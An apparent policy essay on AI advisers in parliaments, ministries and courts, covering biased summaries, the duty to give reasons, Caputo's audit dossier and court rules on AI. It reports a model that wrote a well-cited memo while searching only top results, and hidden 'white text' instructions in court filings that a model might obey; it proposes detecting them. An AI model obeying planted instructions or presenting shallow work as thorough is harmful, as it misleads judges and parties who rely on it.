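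These requests are sensible, but each parliament can adapt the guidelines to its own circumstances, and the IPU cannot make a parliament follow them. "Robust human oversight" could mean that a clerk checks every statement in a summary or only glances at it before sending it out. A parliament that adopts the guidelines still has to decide who does the checking, how much time they get and what happens if they don't do it.

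Such rules are especially hard to enforce against members. A parliament can discipline an employee who puts a confidential paper into a chatbot, but members aren't employees and usually make and enforce their own rules. The IPU found that prohibiting unofficial tools rarely works and recommends providing good official ones. One institution built a tested interface that let staff connect the tools they were already using.

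Rey, who writes about the modernisation of parliaments, notes that the World e-Parliament Report 2026 mostly assigns responsibility for AI to staff and doesn't discuss whether elected members should answer for how their parliament uses it. The report does state that accountability "remains largely unaddressed". Rey argues that IT teams can decide on matters such as cloud services, but that members should help decide on AI for research and drafting because it affects their political work.

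On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in the EU's institutions. The resolution opposes purely automated political decisions and the use of AI to replace human political responsibility, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Parliament adopted it on its own initiative, so it doesn't have the force of law.

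Some rules would be easier to enforce if they applied to the text instead of the tool used to write it. A parliament could refuse to accept an amendment until its staff confirm that every law it cites is in the official database. Staff could check this automatically, without having to find out whether the member used AI, and the rule would catch human mistakes too.

### How an accurate summary can slant a vote

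Checking references won't reveal a political slant, because a summary can mislead members without containing a false sentence. Suppose 240 of the 400 responses to the consultation on the housing-benefit bill oppose the income limit and 160 support it. The adviser has room for four quotations in its summary and chooses three from supporters. Every quotation is genuine and links to its source, so the summary has perfect citation support. But only 25% of the quotations come from opponents, who wrote 60% of the responses.

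The choice of figures can also slant a summary. Raising the limit to 2,200 would cover 12,000 more households and cost 25 million a year. If the ministry spends 5 billion a year on housing, the summary could instead give the cost as 0.5% of that budget, or as about 2,100 a year for each additional household. All three figures are correct, but the cost sounds lower as 0.5% than as 25 million.

Suppose 43 members support the limit, 45 oppose it, and 12 are undecided and rely on the summary. If the undecided members split evenly, the limit fails by 49 votes to 51. If the summary persuades two more of them to support it, the limit passes by 51 to 49. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with health summaries, slanted text changed support for policies only slightly, but a slight change can decide a close vote. A human researcher can also slant a summary, but the risk is greater if all the undecided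 members read the same AI summary, because its slant pushes them in the same direction.

A summary of a consultation should state how many responses took each side, how many were copies, and which distinct arguments they made. Matching the proportions of responses is not enough, because a landlords' association might have sent 100 copies of the same letter, while a single response from a tenants' charity contains the only data on evictions. With that information, a member from each side could check whether the summary presents their strongest argument fairly.

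In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. On more than half of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant. An accurate answer can favour one side when the evidence does, so perceived slant isn't necessarily a fault. But a research service that half of the chamber considers biased has a problem even if its answers are accurate.

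In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models help opposing political sides equally well. It used 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as an essay supporting each party's health policy. A model then judged whether the two responses were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the judge, so small differences between models mean little, but Llama 4's result suggests that the choice of model matters.

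The wording of a request also affects how biased the answer is. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed more bias on charged ones. OpenAI was assessing its own products, but the finding is relevant to parliaments, where a legislator's assistant is more likely to ask why a "cruel" income limit will hurt families than to request a neutral overview.

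All three studies focused mainly on American politics and tested models that their developers have since replaced. A model that treats Republicans and Democrats alike may still treat a small regional party's proposals as marginal, or describe a coalition's compromise in the words of its largest member. A parliament should therefore run its own paired tests whenever it changes the model. It could ask the adviser to argue for and against each of a set of amendments from every party, and have staff from several parties judge the results without knowing which party proposed each amendment. If the cases for one party's amendments are consistently weaker, the parliament should check whether the adviser is slanted or the evidence for those amendments is thinner.

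## What must an executive body record and explain when AI has advised it?

Members of parliament can vote for the housing-benefit bill without explaining why. But the ministry that applies the law generally has to state its grounds for refusing the care worker, an obligation called the duty to give reasons. A court can set the refusal aside if those grounds are unsound. To judge them, the court looks at the administrative record, which contains the documents and evidence on which the executive body based its decision. AI advice complicates the duty because a language model can write convincing reasons for a decision that an official made on other grounds or hardly thought about.

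### What courts require of an agency's reasons

US courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, even if better ones were available. The Supreme Court set this standard in two cases, both called *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. In 1943 the Court rejected this decision because the commission had relied on principles from earlier court rulings, and those principles did not support it. The commission then reached the same result by citing its own experience with the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

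*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The highway safety agency withdrew the rule because it doubted that automatic belts would do much good, but it didn't explain why it could not require airbags instead. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the agency, holding that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

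Suppose these rules applied to the ministry, which refused the care worker because her three-month average was over the limit. On appeal, it could not defend the refusal by arguing for the first time that her hours weren't exceptional, because the caseworker never decided that question. The averaging rule would have to meet the same standard. If a tenants' charity sent in data showing that three months is too short for shift workers, and the AI summary of the consultation left the data out, the ministry might adopt the rule without answering the objection. A court could then strike the rule down.

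The rule in *Chenery* depends on someone at the agency having held the stated reasons when it acted. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation to refuse a claim and has the system write the letter, perhaps nobody held the reasons it gives. *State Farm* depends on the record showing what the agency considered. An official who read only a summary did not consider the 400 responses behind it, so the record should contain both the summary and the responses. An AI adviser can also change between claims, so two care workers with the same facts may get different answers even though the regulation has not changed.

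AI could also improve the reasons agencies give people. Caputo notes that the standard letter refusing a benefit cites obscure criteria and often leaves claimants unable to tell what evidence they lacked. A language model could cheaply write a letter specific to each case. It might tell a disability claimant that her medical evidence did not rule out desk work, and explain which jobs she could still do and what she would need to prove on appeal. But an agency could use such letters to talk people out of appealing, so Caputo wants safeguards to ensure that the letters give the actual reasons.

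### How executive bodies already use AI

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the government's 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them (12%) as high-impact (cited in Caputo, April 2026 version). The inventory counts uses, so these figures don't show how many decisions each system affects or how closely officials follow its advice.

Britain has published more detail about Consult, a tool the government built in-house to sort responses to public consultations into themes. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, the government said Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that using the tool widely could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

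Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is less than 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can't have read them all. That may be fine if they checked a random sample. In 20 hours, they could spend three minutes on each of 400 responses. If they found that Consult had put 5% of these under the wrong theme, the error rate for all the responses would probably be within about two percentage points of that. But an argument that only ten people made would have about an 8% chance of appearing in the sample. Under American law, an agency has to answer significant objections to a proposed rule, and that argument might be the most important objection.

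Stokel-Walker points out that a tool for filtering responses becomes part of the decision once officials rely on it for something important. The record should therefore include the list of themes, the theme the tool assigned to each response, and the results of the checks. It should also show how the tool treated duplicates, since anyone can now use AI to flood a consultation with plausible objections. Caputo suggests counting form letters as a sign of how many people care about an issue, but not as independent evidence. Caputo also suggests publishing the weight given to each kind of comment.

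Using AI to write the reasons is riskier. Stokel-Walker, citing ProPublica, reports that the US government plans to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, partly by drafting the supporting text for rules. That text explains why an agency chose a rule, and under *Chenery* the agency has to defend the rule on those grounds. If officials choose first and Gemini writes the explanation afterwards, the text may give reasons that none of them held. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that judges could strike down rules if agencies use AI to skip required steps.

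False references can also enter the record through outside consultants. In 2025, Deloitte had to correct a report it had written for Australia's employment department about a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The original cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher spotted the errors after the department published the report. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and the firm agreed to repay part of its fee. A ministry that based a new rule on such a report would have to defend the rule with evidence that doesn't exist. A public body should therefore run the same citation checks on reports it buys as on the output of its own AI adviser, and require consultants to disclose how they used AI.

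### Who owes an explanation to whom

The American cases apply to an agency's decision whatever tools it used. Other governments have written rules specifically for automated systems, but some of these don't apply when a person makes the final decision.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | Does it cover AI that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administrative law | The agency | The people affected and the reviewing court | Yes |
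| French administrative code | The public body | The person affected, with details on request | Yes |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal department | The person affected | Yes |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 15 | Whoever controls the personal data | The person affected, on request | Only if the decision legally counts as solely automated |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The public body that uses it | Yes |
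| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The public body that uses a high-risk system | The person affected, on request | Yes, if the decision is based on its output |

In France, the duty comes from a 2016 law. The Défenseur des droits (2025), an official body that protects people's rights, explains that the duty applies whenever an agency uses an algorithm to make or help make a decision about an individual, even if no personal data are involved. On request, the agency must state how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, where they came from, and how it weighted them in that person's case. A French care worker could therefore find out that an AI adviser had recommended the refusal, even though a caseworker signed it.

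In 2018, France also allowed agencies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The law's challengers argued that agencies would be giving up their own judgment, and that with self-learning algorithms they would not even know which rules they had applied. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, upheld the law because it sets three conditions:

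- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the agency must describe the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks.
- The person must be able to appeal to the agency, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion.

The agency must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. Forteza's *Amendement N° CL237* (2018) added this wording while the bill was before parliament. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's review and approval.

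This reasoning makes it hard for a French agency to let a language model decide alone. Most language models don't revise themselves while in use, but a vendor can replace one without telling the agency, which then has no more control than if the model had revised itself. The agency would also struggle to explain in detail how the model handled a claim, because a model's stated reasons often omit factors that influenced its answer. These limits apply only to decisions made without a human, so an agency can avoid them by having a caseworker approve each decision, which makes it crucial whether the caseworker is really deciding.

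Canada's directive applies to systems that assist or replace an official. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The department must also give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision. The directive is government policy and not a statute, so it is easier to change than the French law and probably harder to enforce in court.

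### What a useful explanation contains

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

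An expert for the Austrian court thought that she should receive the formula, the value the company had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores so that she could check her own. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that the company had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a good enough explanation, the court held, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

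The words "actually applied" matter because the equal-weight explanation did not fit the rating that lost her the contract. They require an explanation to be faithful as well as plausible. For the care worker, a letter meeting this standard might state that the system averaged three payslips, compared the average of 2,150 with the limit of 2,000, and would have approved a claim with an average of 2,000 or less. The letter would not mention regulation 9, because the system never found it, but a welfare adviser who knows the regulations could spot the mistake from the reference to the three-month rule.

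Vendors sometimes claim that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases. French law is stricter about decisions made by algorithm alone. An agency may not make them if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. A French ministry that wants to automate decisions therefore needs to settle what it may disclose before it signs the contract.

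The EU data protection rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap for public bodies. The AI Act partly fills this gap for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that authorities use to assess whether someone is entitled to a benefit. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is, when it is likely to fail, and how staff should oversee it. A ministry that builds its own system is also the provider and must write these instructions. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by the decision can ask the ministry to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article applies to a system that helps the ministry draft regulations, because drafting rules is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

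These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 13 therefore does not yet bind the provider of the ministry's system. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties. A claimant who relied on it before December 2027 would probably have to argue that the system already counts as high-risk.

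### A record for the system as well as the decision

Each of these explanations covers a single decision or rule, so it can't reveal a bias that appears only across many cases. Caputo therefore proposes that American agencies keep a record of the system itself.

He starts from the view that the records and procedures American courts use to oversee expert agencies have themselves become a burden. Changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles, for example, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. He argues that AI could make agencies both more capable and easier to oversee, provided the law changes in three ways.

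The first change is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would have to add to the administrative record when it adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The table applies the dossier's nine elements to the ministry's adviser, using invented details.

| Element | What the agency documents | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What the system does, who reviews its output and whether they use their discretion | Recommends an outcome on each claim; caseworkers reject 4% of recommendations |
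| Data | Where the data come from, and known gaps | Tribunal rulings end on 31 March; the vendor has not disclosed its training data |
| Performance | Accuracy overall and for different groups and types of case | 97% correct overall, 79% for irregular earnings |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, and the response to any weaknesses | Statements in fluent and broken English compared |
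| Monitoring | How the agency will notice a decline, and what triggers a review | Staff recheck 200 claims a month and start a review if more than ten are wrong |
| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about one decision, and how reliable it is | Log of passages and outputs; the written rationale may omit real causes |
| Changes | Every change to the model, data or other software, with the reason | Search repaired after it missed regulation 9 |
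| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who may change it | Head of the claims division |
| Contract | Audit rights, access to data, trade secrets and the ability to switch vendors | Vendor must give notice before changing the model |

Caputo would require more detail when the stakes are higher. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, while one that sorts mail would not. He also wants the requirement based in statute, so that people can challenge a decision in court, for example on the grounds that the agency ignored a known weakness.

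### When a new model amounts to a new rule

Second, Caputo's proposal would impose new procedural duties when an update materially changes an AI system. A new model can alter who gets a benefit as much as a new regulation would, but existing law doesn't clearly require an agency to tell anyone about it. Signs of a material change include a shift in how often the system advises approval, in the factors that drive its advice, or in how it treats particular groups. A switch to a different type of model might also deserve closer scrutiny.

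If the ministry compares only approval rates, it could miss an important change. Suppose it runs its old and new models on the same 1,000 past claims, and each advises refusing 120, but only 80 claims are on both lists. The new model would then advise refusing 40 claims that the old one would have approved, and approving 40 that the old one would have refused. If running the old model twice changes its advice on only ten claims, random variation can't explain the difference. At 50,000 claims a year, the new model would advise about 2,000 refusals that the old one would not have.

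After a material change, the agency would update the Dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects. This is less demanding than notice and comment, the normal American rulemaking procedure, in which the agency publishes a draft, accepts comments and responds to the important ones. But Caputo argues that if an update alters the standard the agency applies, the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow the normal procedure. He gives factors for deciding whether a change is material but does not clearly separate changes that need only a notice from those that need the full procedure, so agencies and claimants would probably dispute the difference in court.

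An agency could also object that no rule has changed. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that judges can't require notice and comment when an agency changes its interpretation of its rules, unless the statute does. Caputo replies that his trigger applies only when the standard changes in substance. The 1947 *Chenery* ruling may be a bigger obstacle, because it left agencies largely free to develop policy case by case. The ministry could describe new advice on what counts as "exceptional hours" as policy developed this way. This defence would be less convincing if an update changed thousands of results at once and no official had considered the new policy.

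### Can courts judge an audit?

Caputo calls the third change deference to audit. A court would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had kept the Dossier and had tested and monitored the system, and if an independent auditor had confirmed that the system met set standards. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

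A court can't tell whether a model of air pollution uses the right parameters, so judges would instead check whether the agency validated the model and tracked its performance. The agency's own audit unit would do the first checks. Outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would do independent checks. A central office would review the systems with the greatest impact.

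However, checking that an audit took place is easier than checking that it was good. Suppose auditors find 30 errors in the system's advice on 1,000 claims, so it was right 97% of the time. If only nine of those errors were in the 900 claims with regular earnings, the other 21 were in the 100 claims with irregular earnings, and the system was right on just 79% of those. A judge who saw only the overall figure would defer to a system that was wrong for about one in five people like the care worker. The proposal guards against this by requiring separate figures for different groups and types of case, but someone has to know which groups and types to separate. The standards for an adequate audit would therefore matter more than the court's review, and Caputo leaves much of what they should contain to legislators, the White House budget office or a technical body.

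Claimants such as the care worker would also struggle to find a specific flaw, because they would need access to the system and a budget for thousands of test cases. Publishing the test results and letting claimants' organisations run their own tests would help. If a vendor claimed secrecy, Caputo would let the court show the material to the claimant's experts in confidence.

Deference to audit shouldn't protect the ministry in the care worker's case. Her claim failed because the system missed regulation 9, a legal error that a court can recognise without an audit. American courts also stopped deferring to agencies on what a statute means after *Loper Bright* in 2024. The Dossier's test results would be most useful in cases like that of the two care workers whose hours the system judged differently.

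If a court finds a flaw, it has to decide what happens to past decisions. Cancelling all 50,000 could leave people who were rightly paid waiting for a new decision. Caputo suggests the court could often leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects the problem, but may have to cancel them if the system consistently refused people who were entitled to the benefit. A middle course would be to reopen only the refusals the flaw might have affected, which the ministry could identify from its logs.

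### Will the paperwork grow?

Caputo blames excessive procedure for slowing government down, yet his own solution includes a nine-part file. He acknowledges this tension but argues that audits can take less work per case at scale, because an agency can reuse and automate them. He adds that checking a result generally takes less work than producing it.

Suppose a full audit of the ministry's system costs 500,000, or 10 per claim at 50,000 claims a year. If the vendor makes six material changes a year and each requires a full audit, the annual cost rises to 3 million, or 60 per claim. If the ministry can reuse its tests, so that each audit after the first costs only 50,000, the total is 750,000, or 15 per claim. The cost therefore depends heavily on how often the model changes and how much of the audit the ministry can repeat automatically. A contract that let the ministry keep one version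 for a year would reduce the cost and the number of public notices.

The Dossier would also add to the existing record, so paperwork would almost certainly grow at first. It could shrink later only if courts accepted audits in place of some of the documents that agencies now produce to protect themselves from lawsuits. Caputo says his claim about costs can be tested, and that if audits become more expensive in step with the systems' complexity, the Dossier will be one more layer of procedure and his proposal will have failed. An agency could begin testing this by keeping a Dossier for one high-impact system for a few years and recording the hours spent on it, the errors it revealed and the number of appeals.

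## What may a judge ask an AI adviser, and what must the parties be told?

When the care worker appeals against the refusal of her housing benefit, a tribunal must decide whether her hours were "exceptional" under regulation 9. The ministry could gather whatever evidence it wanted, but the judge relies mostly on what the parties supply. The care worker files her payslips and shift records, the ministry files its decision and its system's log, and each side may answer what the other submits. The judge then deliberates in private and issues a judgment, which must include the judge's own reasons.

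These features limit what an AI adviser can properly contribute. Suppose it searches the web and reports that care homes usually add 12 hours a week in winter. If the judge concludes from this that 15 extra hours are not exceptional, the care worker loses because of a fact she had no chance to dispute. The adviser should therefore search only the case file for facts. Judges have more freedom to research the law, but some legal systems let the parties respond to what they find. A French civil judge, for example, must invite the parties' comments before deciding a case on a legal ground that neither of them raised.

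Parties may also try to manipulate the adviser. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges in England and Wales about "white text", which is text hidden in a document, for example in white type on a white background. A judge would not see a hidden instruction to treat the claim as unfounded, but a language model might follow it. The court's software should compare the text it extracts from a document with what is visible on the page, and flag any difference.

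A judge's questions to the system also reveal what she is thinking. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argue that an AI company in a lawsuit should not be able to revise its strategy after reading the judge's prompts. They want the US courts to negotiate together for access to several companies' models, under contracts that forbid the companies from keeping the prompts or training on them.

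### The law clerk and the Advocate General

Courts have long relied on human advisers, some of whom advise in private and some in public. An American law clerk, often a recent graduate, researches the law, writes memos on pending cases and drafts opinions. The parties never see the memos. Courts accept this because the clerk works under the judge's supervision, must stay out of cases that pose a conflict of interest, and can explain any sentence the judge questions.

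The Advocates General of the Court of Justice of the European Union are members of the court who advise the judges publicly but take no part in their deliberations. When a case raises a new point of law, one of them usually publishes a reasoned opinion on how the court should decide it. The judges may reject the opinion, and anyone can compare it with the judgment to see where they did.

Publishing the advice does not give the parties a right to reply. In *Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that parties must be able to comment on any submission meant to influence a court, even one from an independent legal official. But in 2000 the EU court refused to let a company, Emesa Sugar, comment on an Advocate General's opinion, reasoning that the Advocate General is part of the court. The EU court can reopen the hearing if the case depends on an argument the parties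 have not debated.

A court could not easily apply the same reasoning to a vendor's software, which is not a member of the court. It could instead argue that the software is part of the judge's own research, like a clerk or a legal database. The strength of that argument probably depends on what the judge asks the software to do.

The law clerk is the better model when the judge can check the AI adviser's work against material that the parties already have or can look up. The adviser could list the care worker's shifts from her records, find rulings on seasonal peaks, or edit the judgment once the judge has decided. If the list omits a week, the judge can find the mistake in the records, and so can either party if the mistake ends up in the judgment.

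The Advocate General is the better model when the AI adviser adds something to the case, such as an argument that neither party made or a recommended outcome. The court would send both sides the question, the answer and its sources before the hearing. The care worker's representative could then object that the adviser had overlooked a ruling in her favour. This takes time, so a tribunal with thousands of small appeals could probably do it only for selected questions. The parties would also need the results of tests on the system, because its stated reasons may leave out what produced its recommendation.

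Large searches fit the clerk model, though the judge may find them hard to check. Ho and Martin describe a test of STARA, a system that Stanford researchers built to survey statutes. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court included a 43-page list of federal offices whose heads are legally protected from removal. In less than an hour, STARA found 93% of those offices and at least eight more that plausibly belonged on the list.

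Ho and Martin also asked Claude Fable 5 to review the objections in 88,800 public comments on the withdrawal of environmental regulations. It produced a well-cited memo in 18 minutes. When they checked how it had done this, they found it had looked at only the top ten results of each search. A judge who read only the memo would not have known this, so the system should show its searches alongside the results.

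A judge might also ask for help preparing questions for a hearing. The model that Ho and Martin tested wrote plausible questions, but the number it wrote on each issue was proportional to the space that issue took up in the parties' briefs. Judges often use a hearing to ask about what the parties have avoided.

### How models judge compared with people

Experiments that put a model in the judge's place give some idea of what a judge would get by asking one for a recommendation. Posner and Saran simulated a war-crimes appeal in four versions, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent swayed GPT-4o, while sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges. Law students who took the same test resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

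They regard the judges' flexibility as a strength, because it lets judges depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless we think that students are better judges too. This assumes that the professionals were right to respond to sympathy. The experiment can't establish that, since a likeable defendant may have biased them. The experiment was also small, with 31 judges spread over four versions, or about eight per version, so one judge's vote would change a version's result by about 12 percentage points.

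Models do better when the rules determine the answer. In another experiment, judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

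The largest comparison, Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports six experiments with short case descriptions in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, made about 50,000 decisions in total. People weighed the rule against the circumstances, whereas the models disregarded the law when told to do justice and largely ignored justice when told to follow the law.

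Whoever writes the model's instruction has a lot of power over the outcome. Suppose a care worker files an appeal a day late because her son was in hospital, and the rules allow no exceptions. A model told to apply the law would probably reject the appeal. If told to do justice, the same model would probably let it proceed. The court should therefore keep the exact wording of the question with the answer. Katz and Zamir found that the models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the litigant or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons, which is meant to make judges think harder, had little effect on the models' decisions.

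The models were also much more consistent than people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) similarly found that people disagree with one another far more than models do, even models from different developers. Consistency would help ensure that two care workers with the same shifts get the same answer, but if that answer is wrong, it will be wrong for both.

Compared with human benchmarks, the models tested in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) showed a weaker halo effect, in which someone's prestige makes them seem more credible, but a stronger tendency to see victims as more virtuous. Their answers also varied between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

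A model's work can look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how several models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Some of the rulings they wrote, notably GPT-4.1's, looked enough like real judicial documents that non-experts could have taken them for professional work, but the examiners found that the models fell short of a competent human candidate. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners', so a court can't rely on a second AI to assess the first.

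Most of these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. Ho and Martin cite a newer blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' answers in about 75% of comparisons. But when Ho and Martin asked a model a question that misstated what an earlier case had decided, it reasoned from the false premise. A lawyer's brief that misstates a case could mislead a judge's AI adviser in the same way.

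Judges have also asked models what ordinary words mean. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of a US appeals court asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though it did not determine the outcome. Ho and Martin cite one experiment in which models predicted the common understanding of a phrase about as well as judges did, and another in which small changes to the prompt greatly changed the answers. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises handing the interpretation of legal texts to a model. If a judge asks a model, she should try several wordings and models and show the parties all the answers, since it would be easy to report only the convenient one.

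### What current rules allow

Court rules mostly agree that a judge may not hand the decision over to AI, but they differ on research and disclosure. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises against using AI for legal research or analysis, because public chatbots do not produce convincing analysis. It also warns that their answers about the law often rely heavily on American law.

Interim guidance on AI has applied in the US federal courts since July 2025. Its text is not public, but a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes it. The guidance permits judges and staff to experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it. It recommends that they verify everything the tools produce and consider whether to disclose that they used AI.

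The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) reproduces a stricter policy for the state's courts. Judges and staff may use only approved products, and only after training. They may not upload court filings to a public chatbot, even public ones, because a court might later seal them. The policy treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal research and writing. It doesn't require judges to disclose their use of AI, though the courts' advisory committee has covered disclosure in judges' training.

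Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615/2025, which sorts uses of AI by risk, banning some and attaching safeguards to others. For example, courts may not use AI to predict reoffending from someone's personality traits (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025, *JudgeGPT*). Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the working group for the rules on generative AI. Under the resolution, judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically.

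In judgment T-323/2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge had ruled that an autistic child did not have to pay fees for therapy, and his decision included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision on legal grounds before he consulted ChatGPT. It held that judges who use such tools must verify the output, disclose that they used them and do the reasoning themselves.

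UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals recommend human oversight and transparency but are not binding. Under the EU AI Act, which will be binding, a system is high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case (Annex III, point 8). Recital 61 excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, and states that a human must make the final decision. Courts will have to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

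| Rules | Tasks | Checking | Telling the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Summaries and administration; research and legal analysis not recommended | Judge reads the underlying documents | Not generally required |
| US federal courts | Experiments allowed; caution against delegating decisions | User verifies all output | User considers it |
| New York | Approved products only; no decision-making | User reviews output for errors and bias | Not required |
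| Brazil | Depends on risk; some uses banned | Human review | Judge's choice, with an internal record |
| Colombia | Support only; may not replace the judge's reasoning | Judge verifies output | Required |
| UNESCO | Support only | Human oversight | Recommended |
| EU AI Act | Legal and factual work is high-risk | Human oversight | Required for high-risk systems from December 2027 |

Under the EU rule, a provider can argue that a tool is not high-risk if it only does preparatory work, and a search tool might qualify for this exception. The care worker could also be told that the tribunal used an AI system without being told what the system advised.

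### What judges do in practice

The best evidence on how judges use AI comes from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common task, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Five judges used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

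These figures are uncertain because most of the judges did not respond. Of the 112 who did, 69 had used an AI tool. The share for the whole sample would be 14% if none of the other 390 had used one, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they had used particular tools but later ticking "I don't use AI in my work".

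Almost 40% of the judges reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some were not sure whether their staff used it at all. A third permitted AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge said that a clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and that 10 of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

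The most popular tool was Westlaw's, which 38% of the judges had used, compared with 29% for ChatGPT. Familiar legal products aren't necessarily more accurate. When Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's survey tool to compare ten states' laws on open meetings, it analysed a law on municipal pensions for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee. Claude Fable 5 gave a substantially better answer for at least seven of the states.

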